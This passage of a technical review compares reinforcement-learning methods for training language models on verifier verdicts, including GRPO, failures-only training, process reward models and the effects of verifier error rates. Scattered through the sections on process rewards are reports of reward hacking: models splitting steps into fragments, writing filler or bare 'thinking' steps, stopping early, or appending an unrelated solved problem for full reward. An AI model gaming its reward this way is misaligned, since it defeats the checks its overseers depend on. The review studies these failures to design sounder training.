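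This explanation fits RAFT's good results but is incomplete. Subtracting each group's average reward also gives zero weight to groups whose answers all receive the same reward, but Xiong and colleagues found that this change alone didn't improve the reward. They suspected that instability was the cause. The benefit of dropping all-wrong groups therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training method.

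### Fresh samples

RAFT's results also suggest that RFT did worse in Chaudhry's experiment partly because it sampled answers only once. Chaudhry tested this with three rounds of iterated RFT on the curated prompts, drawing 64 answers per prompt in each round. Accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with one-shot RFT, which closed about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This estimate is rough because iterated RFT also took more training steps and kept more answers, and the gain is not much larger than the variation between machines. The remaining 7.7 points reflect all the other differences, including learning from failures, a higher learning rate and GRPO refreshing its samples 300 times rather than three.

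*Aletheia* comes closer to separating the effect of fresh samples from the effect of learning from failures, because it includes all four combinations of the two. The table gives average accuracy for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Picking at random would score 32.1%.

| | Accepted answers only | Failures too |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 18.7% / 39.9% / 58.6% | 21.1% / 55.9% / 73.9% |
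| Fresh samples | 32.3% / 52.7% / 67.2% | 44.4% / 65.1% / 80.5% |

Fresh samples added 23 points for the smallest model and about 7 for the largest when training included failures, and about 14 and 9 points when it didn't. Fresh sampling helped at every size, but less for larger models. Part of the effect at the smallest size comes from unreadable output. The smallest model trained on fixed data with failures produced a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as wrong.

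Comparing the table's columns shows the effect of learning from failures as well as successes. With fresh samples, including failures added 12 to 13 points at every size. This comparison, between RAFT (with at most five accepted answers per prompt) and GRPO, comes closest to isolating the effect, although the two runs also differed in learning rate and in penalties for badly formatted or overlong answers. The top row isolates it less well because the loss changes along with the data. Its right-hand column uses DPO, which takes pairs of answers and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each result comes from a single seed.

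It isn't clear why learning from failures added 13 points for the 14-billion-parameter judge but almost nothing in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics runs. The task, the starting model and the number of answers per prompt all differed.

### What failures add

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested learning from successes and failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, using either only its correct answers, with a weight of +1, or only its wrong answers, with a weight of −1. Training on only the wrong answers raised accuracy on the test problems from 63.2% to 75.7%. Training on only the correct answers raised it to 74.1%, and GRPO raised it to 76.3%.

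The two halves have the same average update, which makes their similar scores less surprising, but their individual steps differ. Suppose the model can begin a solution in three ways, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only A and B lead to the right answer. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for each option. A gradient step of size one on the drawn option's log-probability raises its logit by one minus its probability and lowers each other option's logit by that other option's probability. A negative weight reverses the signs of these changes.

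| Draw and weight | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B, +1 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C, −1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average, successes only | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Average, failures only | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

When the model draws A and gets a positive weight, B becomes less likely even though it is also correct. B is then drawn less often, so it has fewer chances to recover. Penalizing C raises both correct options in proportion to their current probabilities. Once C has disappeared, failures-only training makes no further updates, while successes-only training keeps raising whichever correct option is drawn at the other's expense, until one of them disappears by chance.

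Zhu and colleagues use the same token-level gradients to explain why training only on successes made their model's answers much less varied, while training only on failures kept nearly all of the starting model's variety. They also updated the model several times per batch, so the averages would not have matched exactly. In a related result, Xiong and colleagues' improved RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Loosening the limit on upward changes in probability preserved more variety and improved RAFT's later results.

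Penalties have a drawback too, because they barely change the choices the model is most confident in. If the model had chosen C with probability 0.99, a penalty would lower C's logit by only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a strength, because wrong answers also contain ordinary grammar that the model should keep. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) treats it as a defect in groups where every answer fails, since a uniform penalty does almost nothing to correct the model's most confident errors.

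A penalty also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. It shifts probability to outputs the model was already likely to produce, which helps only if some of those are good. Zhu and colleagues, who tested only Qwen models, found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone. Including successes at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split on three models and got less favourable results. On a mathematics-trained Qwen2.5 model, either half alone raised the reward, but using both worked better. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either half alone harmed the model. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out when it trained only on successes, and drifted into garbled text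 when it trained only on failures. In a separate test on the Qwen2.5 model, they got the best validation results by giving successes half the usual weight relative to failures. Failures-only training seems to need a strong starting model and a short run, and giving successes some weight is safer.

### More reliable or more capable

A model can score higher by solving new problems or by more consistently solving problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts per problem and counting the problems with at least one success.

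In Chaudhry's experiment, the starting model solved 98 of 100 test problems within 64 attempts, and every trained model solved slightly fewer. GRPO raised the accuracy of a single sampled answer from 42.5% to as much as 77.1%, so its benefit here was reliability. But the starting model had failed only two problems, so the test could hardly have detected a new ability. MATH has the same drawback, because Zhu and colleagues' starting model solved 96.9% of it within 256 attempts. It can still reveal losses, however, and successes-only training lowered the figure to 91.2%. On the harder AIME 2025, failures-only training raised the figure from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

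*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* trained Qwen3-4B on competitive programming problems from CodeContests, using a method that penalises failures but does not reward successes. The penalty is scaled by the share of attempts in a group that passed, so a group in which every attempt failed has no effect.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts |
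|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 25.0% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 26.9% | 67.0% |

The MATH columns come from Zhu and colleagues, who used a different model and an unscaled penalty. On CodeContests, the model trained only on failures solved 16 percentage points more of the problems within 512 attempts than the starting model did. The starting model gained less than one point between 256 and 512 attempts, so a modest number of extra attempts wouldn't have closed the gap. The improvement carried over to problems from other sources. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on CodeContests failures solved 40.6% within 16 attempts, compared with 34.4% for the starting model and 32.6% for GRPO.

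This is the best evidence here that training on verdicts can extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. However, GRPO was at a disadvantage because the training verifier ran only the public tests, and about a fifth of the starting model's programs that passed those tests were wrong. GRPO reinforced these programs, while the failures-only method did not. With a single attempt, GRPO did better, solving 37.2% of CodeContests problems against 26.9% for the failures-only method. Penalising failures alone therefore suits a user who can run and test many programs, while GRPO suits one who will take the first answer.

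## Gating single steps and tokens

RFT and GRPO apply a single weight to all the tokens in an answer. In the multiplication example, this penalised C's correct first line and reinforced B's cancelling errors. Such mixtures of good and bad steps are common. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions to mathematics problems and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the language model Claude checked answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with the right result.

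If the trainer keeps drawing fresh samples, a single weight does less harm than these figures suggest. On average, a step becomes more or less likely according to how much it changes the chance of passing. Suppose a model passes half the time, but only 20% of the time after a certain slip. Some accepted answers will contain the slip, but more rejected ones will, so on average the updates make it less likely. A remark that leaves the chance of passing at 50% gets random updates that cancel out over many samples. For steps like these, the single weight is noisy, and a finer gate could speed up learning. Averaging can't correct errors that leave the final answer right, such as B's cancelling products. It also doesn't help in imitation, where every token of an accepted answer gets the same positive weight, including any slips that the answer later corrects.

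### Training from the last correction onward

Reasoning models often write down a mistake, notice it and try again. In an example from Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model Sees but Does Not Learn*, a solution gives a quarter of 120 apples as 40, then recalculates and gets 30. Ordinary imitation trains a student model on both results. Jang and colleagues' method, Verification-Guided Gradient Masking (VGGM), starts the loss later:

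L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed from t = t_start to the end

Here t_start is the beginning of the last self-checking passage in the solution. If there is no such passage, t_start is 1 and the student learns from the whole solution. The earlier tokens have no loss of their own, but they stay in the context, so the student still sees any mistake in them and learns to write the correction that follows.

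The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet located the last check in each one, and Jang and colleagues marked the place with the word "Wait!". They trained on 12,000 solutions with a check and 8,000 without, and kept 9,848 more problems for a later round of GRPO. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on GSM8K and on two sets of American competition problems, MATH and the 2023 AMC.

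| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 46.5% | 28.2% |
| GRPO | 74.2% | 50.5% | 30.1% |
| Imitation of every token | 78.2% | 67.8% | 52.3% |
| Imitation of every token, then GRPO | 80.7% | 69.0% | 54.1% |
| VGGM | 83.1% | 71.3% | 58.7% |
| VGGM, then GRPO | 87.3% | 74.9% | 62.7% |

The mask improved on plain imitation by 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points, and its lead grew after GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, it added about five points on each test.

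These gains don't show that the student improved because it avoided learning mistakes. The mask depends on the position of the last check, and nobody verified the steps before it. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections in reasoning models' solutions left the answer unchanged, and that usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. If the DeepSeek-R1 solutions follow this pattern, VGGM usually masks a derivation whose answer was already right and trains the student on the confirmation. An error after the last "Wait!" gets full weight, as does any error in a solution without a check.

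Jang and colleagues' measurements suggest another explanation. Imitating every token made the model much more certain of its choices throughout a solution, while VGGM preserved more uncertainty in the early part, where solutions branch into different approaches. That uncertainty would give GRPO more varied solutions to learn from, and masking the opening of a solution could preserve it whether the opening was right or wrong. An experiment that masked equally long openings regardless of corrections could distinguish between the two explanations, but Jang and colleagues compared VGGM only with imitation of every token. They did find that inserting an extra "Wait!" when the trained model answered questions raised VGGM's scores by 1.1 to 2.3 points, while the change for plain imitation ranged from −0.9 to +0.6. This suggests that the student learned something about checking, though its training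 had used the same word as a cue.

Masks can also cover individual false statements, as in VeriFY, or some of the model's parameters, as in GRAFT. Later sections describe both methods.

### Keeping the steps before the first error

Liu and colleagues' method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a process reward model (PRM) to find the first error in each failed answer. The model numbers its steps, the PRM scores them, and the first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the error. They chose this threshold on ProcessBench, a set of solutions whose first errors are known. They argue that a PRM is easier to trust for locating the first error, because that error has a definite position, while nobody can say whether a step's true score is 0.6 or 0.7.

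Each token of a correct answer then gets a value of 1. In a failed answer, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer averages the values within each answer, averages those results over the group to get a baseline, and subtracts the baseline from every token's value. In the multiplication example, suppose C's two lines have the same number of tokens and D goes wrong immediately. The four answers average 1, 1, 0.25 and 0, so the baseline is about 0.56.

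| Part of the group | Mean-centring | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, every token | +0.5 | +0.44 |
| C, 17 × 20 = 340 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| C, 17 × 4 = 58 onward | −0.5 | −0.56 |
| D, every token | −0.5 | −0.56 |

C's correct line is now barely penalized. If the prompt were harder and B had failed in the same way as D, the baseline would be 0.31 and C's first line would have a weight of +0.19. For models already trained on instructions, Liu and colleagues recommend raising any negative weight on a good opening to zero. VPPO doesn't check responses that reach the correct answer, so B's wrong products still get full credit.

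Because the PRM distinguishes between parts of a failed answer, VPPO also learns from groups in which every answer fails. In an idealised problem with H successive choices and very few correct paths, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed falls from roughly 2^H/H to roughly H. If the trainer locates the first error correctly, credit for partial progress lets the model learn one choice at a time instead of having to guess the whole path before it learns anything.

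The gains on real problems were modest. VPPO averaged 35.4% across eight mathematics benchmarks against GRPO's 33.7% with Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.0% against 36.6% with the 8B base model, and 44.8% against 42.9% with the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B. The share of AIME problems that the models solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 2.5 to 6.6 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the correct opening of a failed attempt is worth keeping. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model had failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of these openings. However, this took up to 1,024 extra attempts per problem (32 continuations from each of 32 openings), so more sampling alone might have solved some of them.

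An early version of VPPO rewarded all the correct work before the first error, and the model responded by splitting its work into many tiny steps. A large step that contains an error earns no reward, but if the model splits it up, the pieces before the error count as correct. Liu and colleagues stopped this by withholding the reward from the last tokens before the error, as many as there are in the prompt. This fix is practical, but they expect other tasks may need a different length.

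### When step scores become the reward

VPPO reduces a PRM's output to a single location. Models trained with the scores themselves as the reward have often collapsed. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *PAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a language model as the judge, which scored the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1 under a short rubric. They call this judge a PRM, although it scores whole answers and not separate steps. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Then the answers grew longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum. The collapsed model wrote memorised filler unrelated to the questions.

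Tan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. When the judge mistakenly accepts a long wrong answer, the answer's score can exceed the group's average, which gives it a positive weight. The next groups then contain more such answers, and the judge, which has never processed so many of them, accepts these too.

With a real PRM, the trainer also has to combine the step scores into one number, and the model can exploit each method differently. Adding the scores favours extra steps, since ten steps scoring 0.9 each total 9, while five total 4.5. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write only "thinking" steps, which the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. Averaging lets easy steps hide a bad one. A step scoring 0.1 gives an average of 0.5 when combined with one step scoring 0.9, but 0.82 when combined with nine such steps. When Ye and colleagues added an average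 of step scores to the verdict, their model's answers became long and repetitive. Accuracy was lower than with GRPO on all three models they trained, and on LLaMA-3.2-3B it fell from 23.6% to 15.7%.

Multiplying step scores, or taking the lowest, penalises every risky step, so the safest answer leaves out anything that could be wrong, for example by stopping early. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model learned to stop after one correct opening step, and such answers scored as high as 0.99. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a cruder exploit: the model failed the given problem, appended a different problem with its solution, and received full reward for the combined text.

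Mixing in the verifier's reward doesn't reliably prevent these abuses. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, adding verdicts on 10% of the data did not consistently delay them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a fixed mixture of process and outcome rewards. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Lowering the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem while keeping the early guidance.

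Models don't always collapse. Agrawal and colleagues used the product of the step scores as the whole reward for two Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% under GRPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.0%, compared with 61.7% under GRPO. They trained the larger model through a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far it could drift.

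### VeriGate

VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' own method, uses the PRM only when the verifier's verdicts can't distinguish the answers. It begins with a switch:

- If some answers in a group pass and others fail, VeriGate is identical to GRPO.
- If every answer passes, there is no reward-driven update.
- If every answer fails, the PRM supplies the weights.

In the last case, the trainer first replaces each step's score with a future-cumulated reward, the sum of that score and all later ones in the same answer. If rⱼ is the score of step j and the answer has S steps, this is

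cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

The sum credits an early step for the good work that follows it. The trainer then pools these rewards across every step of every answer in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token gets the resulting weight of its step.

Suppose a group has two failed answers with three steps each. The mean of their six cumulative rewards is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.63.

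| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Answer 1, cumulated reward | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answer 1, token weight | +1.7 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Answer 2, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Answer 2, cumulated reward | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Answer 2, token weight | +0.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Both answers start with equally good steps, but the first step of answer 1 gets more than twice the weight because a better second step follows it.

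Agrawal and colleagues prove that some kinds of reward inflation don't affect these weights. If every cumulated reward in a group changes from c to a · c + b, with a positive, the mean changes in the same way and the standard deviation is multiplied by a. Both a and b then cancel:

(a · c + b − a · c̄ − b) / (a · σ) = (c − c̄) / σ

A phrase that raised every cumulated reward by the same amount would therefore gain the model nothing.

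However, the proof applies to cumulated rewards, not the PRM's raw scores. If a phrase adds 0.1 to every raw score, a step with two more steps after it gains 0.3 while a final step gains 0.1, so the weights change. The sums also depend on length. Suppose two failed answers have two and four steps, and every step scores 0.5. Their first steps have cumulated rewards of 1.0 and 2.0, which become weights of −0.2 and +1.7. The longer answer's first step gets a large positive weight although its steps are no better, and the last step of both answers gets −1.1. *Stop Summation* attributes reward hacking to sums of this kind and recommends using the lowest score from the current step onward, which doesn't grow with the number of steps.

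VeriGate's main safeguard is therefore the switch, and the experiments support this. The table averages six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores as the reward | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
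| VeriGate without the switch | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without cumulated rewards | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to groups in which every answer failed brought the crude product reward from 10.0% to within about one point of VeriGate. This restriction therefore contributed much more than step-level credit.

Agrawal and colleagues state that VeriGate improves average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. These figures are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and by 1.6 points, from 42.0% to 43.6%, for the larger. Relative gains look large where scores are low. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the larger model solved one more problem, raising its score from 6.7% to 10.0%, and this counts as a 50% gain in the average. About 70% of the smaller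 model's total gain came from AMC.

### Comparing answers that have the same verdict

VeriGate never weighs a PRM score against the verifier's verdict. Several other methods use an extra score more often, but compare it only among answers with the same verdict.

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) apply this to failures. In one of their examples, a model solving an optimisation problem wrongly assumes that all four variables are equal, then reasons coherently from there to a wrong answer. The PRM scores this answer 0.736. They subtract 0.643, the average for the failed answers in the group, leaving a bonus of only 0.093 before scaling. Without this subtraction, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, below the 69.7% they got from verdicts alone with twice as many samples.

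The subtraction changes the average update, though they describe it as only reducing noise. Subtracting the same amount from every answer would leave the average unchanged, but they subtract only from failures. The average update on a prompt depends on the gap between the weights of successes and failures. A positive bonus for failures narrows that gap, and removing the bonus widens it again, so the subtraction also strengthens the push toward correct answers.

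PROF, Ye and colleagues' method, uses the PRM to choose which answers to train on. The trainer draws more answers than it needs, for example 16, and keeps eight, balancing passes and failures as evenly as possible. It keeps the passes with the highest average step scores, and selects failures either at random or by keeping those with the weakest steps. The verdicts alone determine the direction of each update, so the model gains nothing from raising the PRM score of a wrong answer.

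Across five benchmarks, the better variant of PROF scored 40.2% against GRPO's 37.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, and 51.7% against 49.9% with the seven-billion-parameter version. PROF uses more compute per update because the trainer generates answers that it then discards, but it also scored higher when Ye and colleagues matched the total compute.

The filter is far from precise. When PROF discarded the lower half of the correct answers, it removed 66% of those Claude had found to contain flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of PROF's correct test answers and 8% of GRPO's. Both figures are well below the untrained model's 26%, though that figure came from a different sample. If the samples are comparable, most of the improvement in reasoning came from the ordinary verdicts.

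PAPO, by Tan and colleagues, changes the weights of correct answers directly. Each answer's weight is the sum of two parts. The first is the usual GRPO weight. The second compares the judge's scores for the correct answers only, again by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It is zero for failed answers and when fewer than two answers pass. Suppose the judge gives A's sound working in the multiplication example a score of 1 and B's cancelling errors a score of 0:

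| Answer | GRPO weight | Process weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Training no longer reinforces B. But the process weight for B would still be −1 if the judge had given it 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small and large differences to the same size. In a group where most answers pass, the GRPO weight for a pass is small, so a correct answer with a low judge score can end up with a negative total weight. If all the answers pass, the judge's scores are the only signal.

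On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO's accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% and then declined, while PAPO reached 51.3%. The share of answers with zero weight rose to 69% under GRPO but stayed near 44% under PAPO. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than GRPO, so more signal alone isn't enough. Using the product of the judge's score and the verdict as a single reward reached only 46.7%. PAPO's advantage therefore seems to depend on both informative scores and a separate comparison among correct answers.

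GAR, or Gradient-Aligned Reward, doesn't need a judge. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, note that many training sets include an expert solution to each problem. For every accepted answer, they compute a vector from the model's last hidden layer and the gradient there, and compare its direction with that of the expert solution's vector. The comparison gives a cosine b, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, a failed answer earns 0 and an accepted one earns

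1 + 0.5 · max(0, b − b̄)

where b̄ is the average cosine of the accepted answers in the group.

On six problems with several valid methods, correct answers had an average cosine of 0.45 if they used the expert's method and 0.13 if they used another. GAR can thus recognise a similar derivation, but it favours the expert's approach over equally valid ones. The preference is mild in a mixed group. If A and B had these cosines, they would earn 1.08 and 1.00, and their weights after GRPO's comparison with C and D would be 1.08 and 0.92. But if all four answers pass, two with each cosine, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and the weights become +1 and −1. Zheng and colleagues prove that the bonus never lowers a correct answer's reward, but the answer's weight can still become negative.

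GAR's reported improvements of up to 52.4% are relative. The 52.4% is a rise from 3.17% to 4.83% on one competition, with REINFORCE++ as the underlying method. GAR improved single-attempt accuracy over GRPO on all four competition benchmarks and for both model sizes, averaged over ten training runs. When Zheng and colleagues removed the verifier's reward and kept only the similarity bonus, accuracy fell well below ordinary GRPO's.

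The next table shows how much each method improved average accuracy over training on verdicts alone. The ranges cover the models each group tested. The benchmarks and baselines differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods.

| Method | Source of the extra score | What it changes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | PRM, to locate the first error | Parts of failed answers | 1.4–1.9 |
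| VeriGate | PRM | Steps, when every answer fails | 1.6–3.0 |
| PROF, better variant | PRM | Which answers to train on | 1.8–3.0 |
| PAPO | Language model with a rubric | Whole correct answers | 3.1–5.3 |
| GAR | Expert solution | Whole correct answers | 1.1–1.2 |

The largest gains come from PAPO, which gives every token in an answer the same weight. It grades correct answers more finely but doesn't identify which of their steps are good or bad. This result is consistent with the VeriGate experiments, where the switch mattered more than step-level credit.

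### The cost of a finer gate

Deciding which steps deserve credit usually requires a learned judge instead of an answer checker, and the problems where step-level credit would help most are also the hardest to judge. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM separated correct from incorrect solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but gave low scores to many correct solutions on the harder DAPO-MATH problems. VeriGate uses the PRM only when every attempt has failed, which happens mostly on hard problems.

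When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on such problems, the verifier's reward stayed close to zero with GRPO, the product reward and VeriGate. A second PRM, not used in training, scored VeriGate's solutions at 0.14 and the product reward's at 0.03, so the steps may have improved even though the final answers were still wrong.

How accurate the judge must be depends on how the trainer uses its scores. PROF uses them only to rank answers within groups that share a verdict, and replacing its 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter one lowered average accuracy only from 51.7% to 51.0%. PAPO turns the scores into weights, and switching to a larger language model with a finer scale raised its OlympiadBench score from 51.3% to 54.7%.

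Tan and colleagues' judge is unusually reliable for this kind of task. On answers that had already passed the checker, it agreed with the majority of three human graders 94.6% of the time. But it is given a reference solution for every problem, and a trainer can supply one only for problems somebody has already solved.

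## What happens when the verifier is wrong

An answer checker is much simpler than a judge of reasoning steps, but it also accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that pass, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that fail.

Gupta and Joshi find that whether a verifier errs more by accepting or by rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, most often written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Program tests mostly err by accepting, because they leave cases out. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, passed 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough suite failed, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Model judges also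 tend to err by accepting, and some can accept empty or irrelevant text. Exceptions include a learned mathematics verifier that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### Random errors and the factor J

The easiest errors to analyse are random ones, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose passing answers get a weight of a and failing answers a weight of b. With a perfect verifier, the average update for a prompt is (a − b) · ∇p, where p is the success rate. With random errors, a correct answer gets a with probability 1 − FNR and b otherwise, while an incorrect answer gets a with probability FPR and b otherwise. Their average weights are

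correct: b + (1 − FNR) · (a − b)

incorrect: b + FPR · (a − b)

The difference between the two is J · (a − b), where

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The average update therefore becomes J · (a − b) · ∇p. It points in the same direction as before if J is positive, vanishes if J is zero and reverses if J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi's survey gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its J is about 0.90. A model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J is about 0.50. Under mean-centring, where a − b is always 1, the judge's errors halve the average update, so training needs about twice as many steps.

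GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts, which the errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor on ∇p becomes J/σ. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers, assuming large groups and the same error rates on every prompt.

| True success rate | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
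| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The wrong answers that the judge accepts reduce the factor most on hard prompts, by more than three-quarters. The correct answers that the rule checker rejects barely affect the factor on hard prompts, but they cut it by almost half on easy ones. Accepting wrong answers also makes the updates on hard prompts noisier. With p = 0.05 and eight answers per group, the judge's errors reduce the share of silent groups from 66% to under 3%, but 88% of the answers that pass are wrong.

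Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that verifier errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. Even in their model, the slowdown can be more than a constant factor. Doubling a long training run cuts the remaining wrong answers to about a quarter if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only halves them if it sometimes does.

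They tested the theory by flipping verdicts at random while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but after two passes over the data, the noisy runs were still less accurate than the run with a perfect verifier. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 20.8% with a perfect verifier. With J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when it mostly erred by accepting incorrect ones. This difference fits the table, since most of the problems were hard for the model.

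A trainer who knows both error rates can correct for them by replacing the reward r with (r − FPR)/J, which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. For the model judge, a pass would count as 1.32 and a fail as −0.67. GRPO's centring and scaling would cancel this change, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) applies its correction after that step. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics. The same type of correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong and matched the model's mistakes.

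*TinyV* (2026) deals more directly with correct answers that the rule checker rejects, using a small model to recheck every rejected answer. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer.

### Where tolerance to random errors ends

Some models can learn despite many random verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30% of the verdicts. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

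How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same verdict, may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing every verdict leaves the group silent. If each verdict instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, the group becomes mixed 57% of the time. When only one verdict changes, GRPO gives that correct answer a weight of −2.65.

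In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used sums of decimal numbers, for which they could check every answer exactly and then add errors deliberately. They trained two models for 500 steps on 32,000 problems, with four answers to each. The table shows how often a single answer to a new problem was correct.

| Errors in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
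| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts every answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |

Random verifier errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.4 points. OLMo's accuracy fell by 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of the right answers and by 6.1 points when it accepted half of the wrong ones, although J is 0.5 in both cases. The J/σ formula predicts this difference once a model solves most problems, but Qwen shows a small difference in the opposite direction. J alone therefore can't predict accuracy after a fixed amount of training.

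Extra computation may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random errors and found that the loss of accuracy persisted when the models wrote many more answers per prompt. This is only indirect evidence against "rate, not fate", which concerns longer training, because more answers per prompt make each update less noisy but don't add updates. A KL penalty is a more definite exception. Gupta and Joshi say that Rad and colleagues' own analysis implies that such a penalty makes accuracy level off at a value that depends on J, so longer training wouldn't help.

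### Errors the model can learn to make

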